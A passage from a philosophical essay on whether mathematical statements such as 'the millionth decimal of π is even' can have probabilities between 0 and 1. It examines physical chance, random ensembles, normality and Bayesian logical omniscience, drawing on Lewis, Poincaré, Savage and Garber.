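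Salmón adds that the same proposition has a chance of 0 when we think of the number as 26. For him, chance therefore depends on what people know and how they think of a thing, and he calls it objective but "largely epistemic". He also gives a one-in-four chance to the claim that a card already drawn but unseen was a club. Lewis would say that this chance is now 0 or 1.

Salmón does recognise a quantity that behaves as Lewis expects. He calls it *modally-adjusted chance*, meaning the chance of something given all the necessary truths, known or unknown. It is always 0 or 1 for a mathematical statement. Salmón thinks ordinary speakers mean something else by "chance", and points to fertility clinics, which quote odds for the sex of an embryo that already exists. He may be right about the word, but if an unknown digit has a chance of one tenth in the ordinary sense he describes, the one tenth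 comes from people's ignorance, and a physical account cannot explain it.

### A digit and a printout of it

Physical accounts can give intermediate probabilities to many events that involve mathematics. Suppose a computer calculates a distant digit of π and errs at most once in a million runs, say because a cosmic ray flips a bit. "The computer prints 7" is a physical event. Its probability is at least 0.999999 if the digit is 7, and at most 0.000001 if it isn't, since the computer would then print 7 only by mistake. We can't tell from the engineering which of these is right, because that depends on the digit.

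Mathematicians use procedures of this kind to test whether a number is prime. These tests make random choices and should give the correct answer with high probability, whatever the number (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Probabilistic primality test*). According to lecture notes by Valiant (2019), Michael Rabin's method is always right about a prime but has a small probability of calling a composite number prime. To test 8,051, the method picks a whole number from 1 to 8,050 at random and does some arithmetic with it. Only 1 and 8,050 give the wrong answer, so the method reports "prime" with probability 2/8,050, or about 0.00025, but the probability that 8,051 *is* prime is still 0 on any physical account.

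"A proof appears by 2030" is also an event. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The theorem always had a probability of 1, but in 1990 "a proof appears by the end of 1995" presumably had a butterfly probability between 0 and 1, since small changes to the world could have affected who worked on the problem and when.

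The probability that a statement will be proved cannot stand in for the probability of the statement itself. Suppose we learn that a conjecture has a physical probability of 0.3 of receiving a correct proof by 2030. A correct proof implies that the conjecture is true, so the conjecture's own physical probability must be at least 0.3. Since that probability can only be 0 or 1, it must be 1, and the conjecture is true. Anyone who knew that the probability of a correct proof was 0.3 could therefore infer that the conjecture was true, so a person who is unsure of the conjecture must also be unsure of the physical probability of a proof.

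### Averaging over the two possible chances

People are often unsure of a chance, and Lewis explains what they should do. His *Principal Principle* says, roughly, that a person who is sure that an outcome has chance x should have credence x in that outcome, unless they have information about it that bypasses the chance, such as a report of how the coin landed. A person who is unsure of the chance should take an average. In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be

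0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

This suggests a way to get an intermediate number for a digit. The chance that the digit is 7 is either 1 or 0, and we don't know which, so we can average:

credence that the digit is 7 = (credence that the chance is 1) × 1 + (credence that the chance is 0) × 0.

The second term is zero, so the formula sets our credence that the digit is 7 equal to our credence that its chance of being 7 is 1. But the chance is 1 exactly when the digit is 7, so the formula doesn't help someone who doesn't already have a credence in either claim.

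Averaging is useful for the coin because the possible chances are facts about the coin that we can investigate without knowing how the next toss will land, for example by weighing the coin or tossing it a thousand times. We can't investigate the chance that a digit is 7 in a comparable way, because we can only learn about that chance by learning about the digit.

Averaging over the computer's printout does not help either. Suppose the computer errs exactly once in a million runs and is equally likely to print each of the nine wrong digits when it does. A person who starts with a credence of one tenth that the digit is 7 should expect the computer to print 7 with probability

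0.1 × 0.999999 + 0.9 × (0.000001 ÷ 9) = 0.1.

The error rate drops out, and the person gets back the one tenth they put in.

The error rate does matter once the computer has printed something. If it prints 7, this person's credence should rise from 0.1 to 0.999999. Someone who began with a credence of one in a million should go up to only 0.9, because for them a correct 7 was nine times as likely as a mistaken one. So we can use physical probability to work out how much to trust a computer, but we also need a starting credence, which has to come from elsewhere.

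### Replies on behalf of physical probability

A defender of physical accounts can say that 0 or 1 is the right answer, because chance doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Mellor (1999), in *Possibility, chance and necessity*, holds that chances measure how possible things are as a matter of fact. A horse with no chance of winning the Derby cannot win it, whatever bettors think. If someone asks in this sense how possible it is for the millionth decimal of π to be even, "not at all" seems correct.

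This reply is consistent, and Lewis could accept it, since he thought science needs both chance and credence and that neither can replace the other. But it means chance is of little use here. Matching one's credence to the chance is useful advice for coins because we can often follow it without knowing the result. For a digit, the chance is 0 or 1, so following the advice means being certain of whatever is true.

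Another reply is that the digit has no chance at all. *Chance versus Randomness* argues that chance belongs to the process that leads to an outcome. A coin can lie heads up because somebody tossed it or because somebody placed it that way, and only in the first case did it come up heads by chance. No physical process made the millionth decimal of π odd, although physical processes can reveal that it is. Mellor allows that some statements may have no chance, "zero or otherwise", at least among those that could have been either true or false.

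Nolan (2016), in *Chance and Necessity*, gives a reason to believe in such gaps. In his example, "Charlie" names whichever of 1,000 nitrogen-17 atoms decays next, which turns out to be atom 17. Nitrogen-17 has a half-life of a little under five seconds, so the chance that atom 17 will decay within five seconds is slightly more than one half. But somebody who knows how Charlie got its name should be almost certain that Charlie will decay within that time, because at least one of the 1,000 atoms almost certainly will. Although Charlie is atom 17, Nolan concludes that, of the two statements, only the one about atom 17 has a chance. He would prefer to start with the events to which our best physical theories assign chances and extend chance from there to other statements. Physics assigns no chances to the digits of π, so such an extension could reasonably leave them out.

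Wu could adopt this reply only by restricting the definition, which currently gives a value for any test r. The reply would also make little practical difference. Nolan points out that we can bet on statements that lack chances, which is awkward for decision theories that assume every outcome has a chance. Someone pricing a bet on a digit needs a number, and "undefined" helps them no more than "0 or 1, depending on the digit".

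We could also keep Wu's method but vary the axioms of mathematics instead of the atoms. The probability of a statement would then be the share of nearby axiom systems in which it holds. But a digit of π can be found by a finite calculation, which any consistent system containing basic arithmetic can reproduce. All these systems therefore give the same digit, and the share is again 0 or 1. A system without enough arithmetic may not settle the digit, and an inconsistent one proves every answer. If we change the axioms so that "π" stands for some other number, the statement is no longer about π.

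Varying the axioms might work better for statements that the usual axioms leave open, because some extensions of the axioms make such a statement true and others make it false. But we would still need a distance between axiom systems and a way to weight them. Wu could hope that chaos would make the choice of weighting unimportant for coins, but we have no equivalent of chaos for axiom systems. The resulting probability would also not be physical. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) discusses the related idea of using "virtual information states" to treat uncertainty about deductions as if it were physical uncertainty, and questions whether probability theory is appropriate for deductive uncertainty treated this way.

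The most radical reply is that a digit has no definite value until somebody computes it, so an uncomputed digit is as undetermined as the result of a future toss. Peter Trueb computed about 22.5 trillion decimal digits of π in 2016. On this view, the last of them had no value until someone first computed it.

Some philosophers of mathematics deny that there are mathematical truths beyond what we can establish. The best known of them, the intuitionists, still accept that a statement is true or false if a finite calculation would settle it. Their doubts concern claims about the whole infinite expansion of pi, such as the claim that a certain pattern never occurs in it. *Digits of pi* (2025) gives weight to how much the decimals look like random draws, but still describes them as a single, deterministic, computable sequence.

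Even if the digit came into existence only when it was calculated, a physical account would not give a probability of one tenth. Unlike tosses of the same coin, correct calculations of the same digit of π always give the same result. So among the universes near ours where somebody calculates the digit correctly, the result is 7 in either all of them or none.

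## Adding chance by choosing the digit or the calculation at random

Correct calculations of the same digit of π always agree, but digits at different positions can differ. A defender of physical probability can therefore look for chance in how someone chooses which digit to bet on. A roulette wheel can pick the position, even though it has no influence on the digit there. Some calculations also include random steps, which have ordinary physical probabilities. Both methods give numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but these may not be probabilities of the original statement.

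### Carroll's bet on the millionth digit

The physicist Sean Carroll used the digits of π to challenge Albrecht and Phillips, who hold that every useful probability of a physical event has a quantum source. At a workshop in January 2011, he suggested betting on the millionth digit. A person who gives each of the ten values a probability of one tenth should do well against anyone who favours a particular value. No quantum event affects the digits, so this probability seems to be useful without having a quantum source.

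Albrecht and Phillips admit that this looks like an ideal counterexample. Their reply begins by replacing the single bet with a long series of bets, whose average payout they write as

P_π = lim (1/N_tot) × Σ (N_π^i − 4.5) = 0, as N_tot grows without bound.

The sum runs over an *ensemble*, the collection of digit positions that the bettors use. N_tot is the number of positions in it, and N_π^i is the digit of π at position i. For example, a bettor could pay $4.50 for each bet and receive the digit in dollars. The digits 0 to 9 average 4.5, so this is a fair price if all ten are equally common. The formula then means that the bettor's average profit approaches zero.

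Whether the bet is fair depends on which positions are on the list. If every position holds a 1, the bettor loses $3.50 each time, and if every position holds a 9, the bettor gains $4.50. Anyone who knows enough digits can write such a list. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all the randomness in such bets comes from how the bettors pick the positions. The bet seems fair because nobody expects the positions to have been chosen based on their digits. In their view, quantum noise keeps positions and digits unrelated, whether it acts through a roulette wheel or through the neurons of a person who thinks up a starting number for a computer's random number generator.

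The first fifty decimals of π are enough to see how this works. Samora (2026), in *The Afterlife of Pi*, prints them among the 607 decimals that the schoolmaster William Shanks published in 1853:

14159 26535 89793 23846 26433 83279 50288 41971 69399 37510

Twenty of the fifty digits are even, so if a wheel with fifty equal pockets picks the position, the physical probability of an even digit is 20/50, or 0.4. Someone who has read the digits could instead offer a draw from positions 2, 6, 7 and 11, which hold 4, 2, 6 and 8. Even if that draw is fair, the probability of an even digit is 1. With positions 1, 3, 4 and 5, it is 0. A person who knows nothing about the digits, or about how the list of positions was chosen, will say 0.5 in all three cases.

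That person's 0.5 is a reasonable credence, but it differs from the physical probability in each case. A person who repeatedly bets a dollar on "even" at even odds in the fair draw from fifty loses an average of 20 cents per bet. The payout formula also gives a nonzero result for this draw. The fifty digits add up to 244, an average of 4.88, so the bettor who pays $4.50 gains 38 cents per bet on average.

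Suppose the wheel stops at 17. The 17th decimal is 3. Before the spin, "the digit that the wheel picks is even" had a physical probability of 0.4, but "the 17th decimal is even" had a probability of 0, and it still does. Likewise, a random draw from the first million decimals gives an even digit with a probability of 0.499748, but given that the draw lands on the millionth position, the probability is 0. Carroll's bet specified the position, so the probability given that position would have to be a half.

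Albrecht and Phillips could answer that Carroll's choice of the millionth digit was in a sense random, since slightly different neural noise might have led him to name another position. But people who need an example of a distant digit tend to pick a round number. The choice would then be among a few round positions, and nothing guarantees that half of those hold even digits. For instance, the tenth, hundredth and millionth decimals of pi are all odd (5, 9 and 1).

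It also seems possible to bet successfully without choosing anything at random. Suppose two people bet a dollar on each of the first million decimals, and one of them always takes "even" at even odds. That person wins 499,748 times and loses 500,252 times, for a total loss of $504, or about a twentieth of a cent per bet. The odds were very nearly fair because almost exactly half of those digits are even. Albrecht and Phillips could still say that the bettors' brains settled on this simple rule without consulting the digits. But only a strange rule would do much better or worse, so quantum noise contributes very little to the result.

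Their reply therefore explains why a cheat can win at this game and shows that a winning record is always a property of a series of bets. It does not give the millionth digit a physical probability of one half, and they did not intend it to.

### Logarithm tables

The million bets came out nearly even because even and odd digits are nearly equally common in the first million decimals. Mathematicians once expected something similar of tables of logarithms, but they were wrong.

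The common logarithm of a number n is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give n. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and that of 2,000 is about 3.301. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré imagines picking one of the first 10,000 logarithms in a table at random and asks for the probability that its third decimal is even. He answers one half without hesitation. To check, we could write +1 for every even third decimal and −1 for every odd one, and take the average. Poincaré says he can prove that this average is smaller than 0.003, using only the fact that the logarithm changes smoothly. The argument resembles the one for his red and black wheel, because as n increases, the third decimal alternates between even and odd over short runs of numbers, and neighbouring runs have nearly the same length.

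*Poincaré's conjecture and the distribution of digits in logarithm tables* (Thorp and Whitley, 1971) also credits Poincaré with a stronger belief, that in any column of the table the share of even digits approaches one half as the table grows. The mathematician Jérôme Franel disproved this in 1917; the share does not approach any limit.

The first decimal shows why. The numbers from 1,000 to 1,258 have logarithms between 3.0 and 3.1, so their first decimal is 0. From 1,259 to 1,584 it is 1, and from 1,585 to 1,995 it is 2. It changes whenever n has grown by a factor of r = 10^0.1, or about 1.259, so each run of numbers is about 1.259 times as long as the run before it. Counting the runs gives these totals:

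| Table covers the numbers from 1 to | Even first decimals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 444 | 44.4% |
| 1,258 | 703 | 55.9% |
| 1,584 | 703 | 44.4% |
| 1,995 | 1,114 | 55.8% |
| 9,999 | 4,429 | 44.3% |
| 12,589 | 7,019 | 55.8% |

If a long table stops at the end of an odd run, each even run can be paired with the odd run after it, which is r times as long, so the even share is close to 1/(1 + r), or 44.3%. If the table stops at the end of an even run, each even run can be paired with the odd run before it, which is shorter by the same factor, so the even share is close to r/(1 + r), or 55.7%. Making the table longer doesn't bring these two shares closer together, because the last run always contains about a fifth of all the numbers so far. On Poincaré's wheel, by contrast, faster spins make each band a smaller part of the whole range of speeds.

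The share varies less in later decimal places. For the third decimal, r is 10^0.001, and the share moves between about 49.94% and 50.06%. Franel's result therefore barely changes Poincaré's answer about the table of 10,000, and refutes only the belief about the limit.

Individual digits are even less equally common. In a long table that stops just before a power of ten, the first decimal of the logarithm is 0 for about 2.9% of the numbers and 9 for about 22.9%. Huron (1951), in *Sur la répartition des décimales de rang donné dans les tables numériques*, reports that Franel had proved that higher digits are more frequent, and compares his own formulas with a printed table. The second decimals of the logarithms of 2 to 999 average 4.683 in the table, compared with 4.686 from his formula and 4.5 if all digits were equally common.

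So there is no single answer to "How probable is it that the logarithm of a whole number has an even first decimal?" If we draw a number at random from a particular table, the probability is definite, but it depends on where the table ends. We could force a limit by giving each number n a weight of 1/n, so that the weighted share of even digits approaches exactly one half, but nothing about the logarithms requires us to count that way.

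Nobody can make a fair draw from all the positions in an infinite list, such as the decimals of π, because equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. Their total would be infinite if each were positive and 0 if each were 0. People therefore take longer and longer finite stretches, starting from the first decimal, and look for the limit of a share, such as the share of even digits. The limit depends on the order in which the positions are listed. If π contains infinitely many even digits and infinitely many odd ones, we could list the positions so that two even digits follow each odd one, and the share of even digits would approach two thirds.

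### Normal numbers and the known digits of π

Mathematicians expect π to be normal, which would mean that the share of each digit approaches a limit as we count more decimals in their usual order. *On the Random Character of Fundamental Constant Expansions* (Bailey and Crandall, 2001) defines a number as *normal to base b* if every block of k digits appears in its base-b expansion with a limiting frequency of b^(−k). In a number normal to base ten, a 7 appears one tenth of the time and "37" one hundredth of the time.

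Almost all numbers are normal. If we rolled a fair ten-sided die forever and used the results as the decimal digits of a number, that number would be normal with probability 1. But proving that a particular number is normal is very hard unless somebody constructed it for the purpose. In 2001 Bailey and Crandall wrote that nobody had done this for any fundamental constant in any base. In August 2026 Razeto and Rossi still described the normality of π as unproved in *Can π generate itself?*, and no proof seems to have appeared by early December. Even the much simpler question of whether 0 and 1 are equally common among the binary digits of √2 is open. Stephan (2026) notes this in *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false*, which refutes a condition behind an earlier claim that they are.

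Bailey and Crandall do show that π would be normal to base 2 if a general hypothesis about certain repeated calculations is true. The one for π begins with 0. At each step we multiply the current number by 16, add a small fraction that depends on the step, and throw away the whole-number part. If the results spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, π is normal to base 16 and therefore to base 2. (This would not settle the decimals, since a number can be normal to one base and not to another.)

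As with Wu's butterflies, small differences grow quickly in this calculation. Each multiplication by 16 makes a difference 16 times larger, so two nearby starting numbers soon lead to unrelated results. The decimals of π work the same way with a factor of 10. Suppose somebody picks a number at random between 3.1 and 3.2, with any reasonably smooth spread. Its millionth decimal alternates between even and odd over extremely thin bands, so the probability that it is even is extremely close to one half. This is the method of arbitrary functions, applied to numbers instead of wheels. But the number picked will not be π. The starting point for π is fixed, so there is no spread for the bands to divide.

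People have been counting the digits of π for a long time to see whether they look random. Augustus De Morgan noticed that Shanks's 607 decimals contained few 7s, and Samora gives the count as 44, where equal shares would give about 61. If the digits were independent random draws, the probability of so few 7s would be a little over 1%. But De Morgan could have noticed a shortage of any of the ten digits, and the probability that at least one of them would be so rare is roughly one in eight. (About the last 80 of Shanks's decimals were also wrong.)

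In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), the philosopher Charles Peirce looked for regularity in the spacing of the 5s by dividing 700 digits into 70 groups of ten. He found 33 groups with exactly one 5, where random digits would give about 27. Peirce thought this might mean the 5s were slightly more evenly spaced than chance would make them, but added that "there is not much certainty about it".

A calculation that finished at the end of 2025 reached 314 trillion decimals of π, and Razeto and Rossi used them in place of random numbers to estimate π. They cut the digits into about 22.4 trillion groups and read each group as the two coordinates of a point in a square. If the points are evenly spread, a share of π/4 should fall inside a quarter circle whose radius is the side of the square. Multiplying the observed share by 4 gave 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. The true value is 3.14159265.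 A random source would miss by at least that much about 17% of the time, so this test gives no reason to doubt that the digits behave like random numbers.

They also counted how often each of the ten million possible seven-digit blocks occurred in each of the 628 files that hold the digits. The counts varied about as much as they would for random digits.

These are strong results about the digits tested, and someone who has to bet on the next digit can reasonably rely on them. They cannot prove that π is normal, as Razeto and Rossi acknowledge. A number that matched π for 314 trillion decimals and then continued with only 7s would pass the same tests, though it would not be normal.

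A proof that π is normal would not give a probability for the millionth decimal either. A normal number stays normal if we change finitely many of its digits, because the limiting frequencies stay the same. Replacing the first million decimals of π with 7s, for example, would not affect whether it is normal. So normality places no restriction on any particular digit.

A normal number can also be completely predictable. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) uses Champernowne's number to show that good statistics do not guarantee randomness. Its decimals are the whole numbers written in order, 0.123456789101112…, and it is normal in base ten. Of the first million decimals, the numbers up to 99,999 fill 488,889. The other 511,111 contain 85,185 six-digit numbers and the first digit of the next, 185,185, so the millionth decimal is 1. Someone who knows how the number was built can work this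 out in a minute, and should not give "the millionth decimal is even" a probability of one half just because the limiting share of even digits is one half.

For a draw from the first 314 trillion decimals, however, we don't need normality, because the digit counts in that range determine the physical probability.

### The Statistician's Stooge

Chance can also enter through the calculation. Leonard Savage asked how a theory of probability could let a person learn merely by thinking or computing. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) lists an idea of the statistician I. J. Good among the existing replies. In Good's idea, an assistant called the "Statistician's Stooge" runs a random experiment and passes on only part of the result.

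Suppose a statistician does not know the value of 2/π. A square drawn inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle, has an area of 2. The circle has an area of π, so the square covers 2/π of it. The Stooge picks 10,000 points in the circle at random and reports that 6,380 of them fell inside the square. The statistician estimates 2/π as 0.638, with a standard error of about 0.005. This is close to the true value, 0.6366, so the statistician has learned something about a mathematical constant from an ordinary experiment.

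A physical account can easily explain the Stooge's report. Each point has a probability of 2/π of landing in the square, and the probability of any particular count follows from that. An interval that extends two standard errors either side of the estimate will contain 2/π in about 95% of such experiments, which measures how reliable the method is. In this experiment the interval runs from about 0.628 to 0.648, but the physical probability that it contains 2/π is 1, not 95%. If the interval had missed 2/π, that probability would have been 0.

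The method also requires, oddly, that the Stooge not reveal where the points fell. The Stooge picks points evenly over the circle, so any given set of 10,000 points is equally probable whatever the statistician believes about 2/π. By the usual rule for learning from evidence, the full list of coordinates should therefore leave those beliefs unchanged. Yet the count, which only summarizes that list, is supposed to change them. Statisticians normally accept a principle of total evidence, which says that a person should use everything they know, but here the statistician can learn from the experiment only without seeing the coordinates. Seidenfeld and colleagues list this failure of total evidence alongside the Stooge, and propose instead to measure how incoherent a person's probabilities are.

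Someone with the coordinates could count the points that lie in the square and arrive at 0.638. But counting them is a calculation from things already known, which is the kind of learning Savage asked about. The Stooge avoids this difficulty by doing the calculation out of the statistician's sight.

Physical randomness may not be what makes such estimates accurate. Razeto and Rossi carried out nearly the same experiment with no Stooge and no random draw, taking their points from the digits of π. Their error was about what a random source would have given, because an even spread of points was enough. Albrecht and Phillips had suggested that it is hard even to imagine a classical source of numbers with the necessary lack of correlation, and cited the failures of ordinary random number generators. The digits of π seem to be such a source, at least at this scale.

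### Testing whether a large number is prime

Chance is more useful in randomized tests for primes. A prime always passes Rabin's test, while a composite number (a product of smaller numbers) passes with a probability of at most 1/4, and often far less. Rounds that use fresh random numbers are independent, so a composite passes ten of them with a probability of at most (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

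A composite number has a one in a million chance of passing ten rounds. This doesn't mean that a number that has passed is prime with a probability of 0.999999, because that probability also depends on how common primes are among the numbers we test.

Take a number near 10³⁰⁰. About one in 691 whole numbers of that size is prime, so the odds on a randomly drawn one are about 1 to 690. A prime is at least 1,048,576 times as likely as a composite to pass ten rounds, so the odds after ten passes are at least

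(1/690) × 1,048,576 ≈ 1,500 to 1

in favour of a prime. The probability that the number is composite is therefore below about 0.07%.

When a machine draws the number at random, the randomness can be entirely physical, because the draw and each round of the test are physical processes. If the machine draws and tests many numbers, at most about one in 1,500 of those it accepts as prime should be composite. Someone who needs large primes, for example to make encryption keys, can rely on that figure.

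If somebody hands us a particular number, the error rate of the test is still physical, because the computer still makes random choices. But the starting odds of 1 to 690 are no longer physical, because no physical process picked this number from its neighbours, or if one did, we may know nothing about it. Suppose a stranger sent the number, and we suspect the stranger wants us to accept a composite. We might start with odds of 1 to a billion that it is prime. If the number was built to pass as often as a composite can, ten passes raise the odds to about 1 to 950, so we should still think it composite. Ten more passes would raise them to about 1,100 to 1.

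Enough rounds of the test will overcome almost any starting odds, so people who use it seldom worry about them. They still need some starting odds, however many rounds they run, just as we needed a starting credence for the computer that printed a digit. But when the number being tested is drawn at random, the draw can supply those odds.

### Choosing an ensemble

In each of these cases, adding chance gives a probability to a new statement rather than to the original one. "The digit that the wheel picks is even" is about the wheel as well as π, and "the number that the machine picked is prime" is about the machine as well as arithmetic. We can use these probabilities when a wheel or machine actually made the choice. For a fixed statement, we first have to choose a collection to place it in, and different collections give different probabilities.

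Poincaré saw this difficulty in the simplest definition of probability, the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones. Two dice have 36 ordered results, of which 11 include a six, so the probability of a six is 0.306. If we ignore which die shows which number, there are 21 combinations, of which 6 include a six, and the probability is 0.286. To prefer the first count, we have to say that its 36 cases are equally probable, and so, as he puts it, we "define the probable by the probable". We can throw dice many times to see which number fits, but we can't do the same for the millionth decimal of π, because it is the same every time we calculate it.

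For the digit, the obvious collection to choose from is the other digits of π, and most ways of choosing give a probability near one half. A single conjecture has no such obvious collection. For example, if we treat π as a number whose decimals came from rolling a ten-sided die, the conjecture that π is normal has probability 1. But by the same argument, the probability that a computer program can generate the decimals of π is 0, because there are so many more numbers than programs, yet programs do generate them and have produced 314 trillion so far. Any collection we use has to account for the ways in which π is special, and we don't know which of them matter to normality.

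We could instead treat the conjecture as one of a collection and ask what fraction of the collection turned out to be true. We would have to decide whether to include all published conjectures, only those about the digits of constants, or only those that stayed unsettled through a century of attempts. Even then, no one drew this conjecture from the collection at random.

Poincaré discusses the French Academy of Sciences, which refused to examine attempts to square the circle (construct a square of the same area with ruler and compass) even before mathematicians proved it impossible. Its members thought the author of an attempt was more likely to be one more madman than an unknown person who had found what so many had sought in vain. Poincaré calls their reasons very good but "purely psychological", and denies that objective probability has anything to do with them. He thought objective probability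 did apply to the logarithms, where there was a table to draw from.

A proposal from an online forum is meant to keep the advantages of an ensemble without a physical draw. It groups the digit with the many other digits of π about which a person knows equally little. To build this ensemble, the person asks of each position, "Do I know more or less about this digit than about the one I have to bet on?" If the answer is no, the person includes that position. About half of the digits in the ensemble are even, so the probability that the digit being bet on is even is one half. The exact position, say 1,253,725,569, is irrelevant until the person learns something that connects it with a value, and once the person has seen the digit, it no longer belongs in the ensemble.

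On this proposal, a coin toss is like a digit because repeating it under exactly the same conditions always gives the same result. We get a probability of one half only because we group the toss with others that differ in ways we know nothing about. The proposal also explains why people find one half so natural for the digit, and why the answer should change when they learn more.

However, it needs two assumptions. One is that about half of the unknown digits are even. We can check this by counting for digits that someone has computed, but for the infinitely many others we have to extrapolate from the known ones. Franel's result shows that a share can stay nearly constant for a long stretch and then change.

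The other assumption is that we can tell when we know equally little about two statements. This is fairly easy for digits, but for conjectures the test seems to be whether we would give the two statements the same probability. If so, we can't use the ensemble to work out what that probability should be, and our definition of probability is again circular.

The proposal is also not a physical account, and its author does not offer it as one. The collection of unknown digits depends on what a particular person knows, not on physics, and no physical device, such as a wheel, picks a digit from it. Someone who has looked up the millionth decimal has a different collection from someone who hasn't, and so a different probability, but physical chance has to be the same for both.

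## Why ordinary degrees of belief also give 0 or 1

The standard Bayesian theory of credences, or degrees of belief, also gives every statement about the millionth decimal of π a probability of 0 or 1, because it assumes logical omniscience. It is the obvious alternative to the physical accounts, since a probability that changes when someone looks up a digit is a credence. The theory combines the axioms of probability with a rule for learning, *conditionalization*, under which a person's credence in p after learning q should equal their earlier credence in p given q.

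### Savage's challenge

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, pointed out that anyone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. He also considered leaving the theory alone and changing how people use it.

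Seidenfeld and colleagues trace the problem to a betting game that Bruno de Finetti used to justify the axioms. A bookie sets a price p for a ticket that pays X dollars, where X may depend on the state of the world, w. A gambler then chooses a number α. If α is positive, the bookie must buy α tickets at that price, and if it is negative, the bookie must sell them. Either way the bookie ends up with

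α [X(w) − p].

The bookie's prices are *incoherent* if the gambler can choose a finite set of bets on which the bookie loses in every state. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they are all expected values under a single probability distribution over the states.

For a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin lands heads, a price of 50 cents is coherent. The bookie loses 50 cents in one state and gains 50 cents in the other, whichever side the gambler takes. The sixth decimal of π is different:

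1. The sixth decimal is 2, and since this is a mathematical fact, it is 2 in every state.
2. A ticket that pays a dollar if the sixth decimal is 2 therefore has X(w) = 1 for every w.
3. Its expected value is 1, however we spread probability over the states.
4. Suppose the bookie charges 10 cents. The gambler chooses α = −1, and the bookie gets −(1 − 0.1), a loss of 90 cents, in every state.

The bookie also loses by paying 10 cents for a ticket on "the sixth decimal is 7", because that ticket never pays. Only prices of 0 and 1 protect the bookie from a guaranteed loss.

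But the gambler has to know which bet to make. Suppose the bookie offers ten tickets on the sixth decimal of π, one for each digit, at 10 cents each. A gambler who doesn't know the decimal can't tell which ticket to buy, and buying all ten costs a dollar and returns a dollar. If the tickets cost 12 cents each, the same gambler can sell the bookie all ten for $1.20 and pay out only a dollar, whatever the decimal is. De Finetti's definition rules out both sets of prices. The bookie can correct the second set by adding up the prices, but has to compute the decimal to correct the first.

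Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls this treatment of logical ignorance absurd. For example, he says that not knowing the smallest prime above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Most proposed repairs to the theory aim to forbid the 12-cent prices and permit the 10-cent ones. Logical induction, a later method, takes a related approach by guarding only against traders whose strategies can be computed efficiently.

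### Hacking: only what the reasoner knows

Ian Hacking's proposal, also from 1967, lets the reasoner's knowledge determine which states count. In effect, it replaces "logically true" in the axioms with "known to be true". A statement must have probability 1 if the reasoner knows it. If the reasoner knows that two statements exclude each other, the probability that either is true must equal the sum of their probabilities.

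Most people know that the sixth decimal of π is exactly one of ten digits, so their credences in those ten digits must add up to 1. A credence of one tenth in each is therefore acceptable, but 0.12 in each is not, because the total would be 1.2.

However, the proposal also allows some prices that guarantee a loss. Someone might give 0.4 to "8,051 is prime" and 0.5 to "8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers greater than 1". A gambler could then buy both tickets for 90 cents and be sure to collect a dollar. Hacking's rule allows these prices if the person hasn't noticed that one of the statements must be true. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what is left of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent prices. Garber objects to such proposals because they preserve little of probability's mathematical structure and bring the disputed notion of knowledge into the theory.

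The rule also doesn't single out one tenth. Someone who gives 0.91 to "the sixth decimal is 7" and 0.01 to each of the other nine digits still obeys it.

### Garber: treating a statement as a single unit

Garber wanted to keep coherence and change what counts as a state of the world. He contrasted two pictures of Bayesian theory. In the global picture, the theory describes a scientific robot whose language can express every hypothesis and all of mathematics, so the states are the logically possible worlds. In the local picture, the theory is more like a pocket calculator. For each problem, we enter only the statements we care about and treat each as an unanalysed unit, so the states are all the ways of marking these units true or false.

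For a bet on the millionth decimal of π, we could enter "the millionth decimal is even" into the calculator as a single unit, E, which is true in one state and false in the other. The calculator isn't given the definition of π, so any credence in E from 0 to 1 is coherent. The bettor still knows what E means, and uses that knowledge to choose the credence and to recognise a proof.

Garber also enters statements about logic, such as "A implies B", as units. To make these behave like implications, he adds one condition:

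P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

In other words, the reasoner gives no credence to the combination in which A is true, A implies B, and B is false. Garber proves that some probability function meets this condition and still gives every "A implies B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. (A tautology is a statement that is true under every marking of its units.)

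This blocks the argument that credence 1 in the axioms of arithmetic requires credence 1 in all their consequences. Let A be the axioms together with the definition of π, and suppose the bettor has credence 1 in A. The condition then requires only that the credence in E be at least as high as the credence in "A implies E", and that the credence in "not E" be at least as high as the credence in "A implies not E". If the bettor is sure that exactly one of E and "not E" follows from A, the credences in the two implications add up to 1, so the credence in E must equal the credence in "A implies E", and both can be one half.

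Garber designed the method to explain Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit. Let h be general relativity, e the drift that astronomers had long known about, and L the statement that h implies e. Since e is certain already, observing it again can't raise the credence in h. Learning L can, if the starting credences are like these (the numbers are invented):

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
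| h is true | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| h is false | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The credence in h is 0.30 before the calculation. Afterward, only the column for L remains, so the credence becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50.

Garber rejects the alternative of dropping the requirement of coherence at each moment and restoring as much of it as possible after each discovery. Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.4 in h and 0.3 in "h and e", and then learns that h implies e. The two credences must now be equal. But the scientist could lower the credence in h to 0.3, raise the credence in "h and e" to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5, and the rule gives no reason to choose one of these over the others. And if e was certain from the start, the two credences were already equal, so under this rule Einstein would have had nothing to change.

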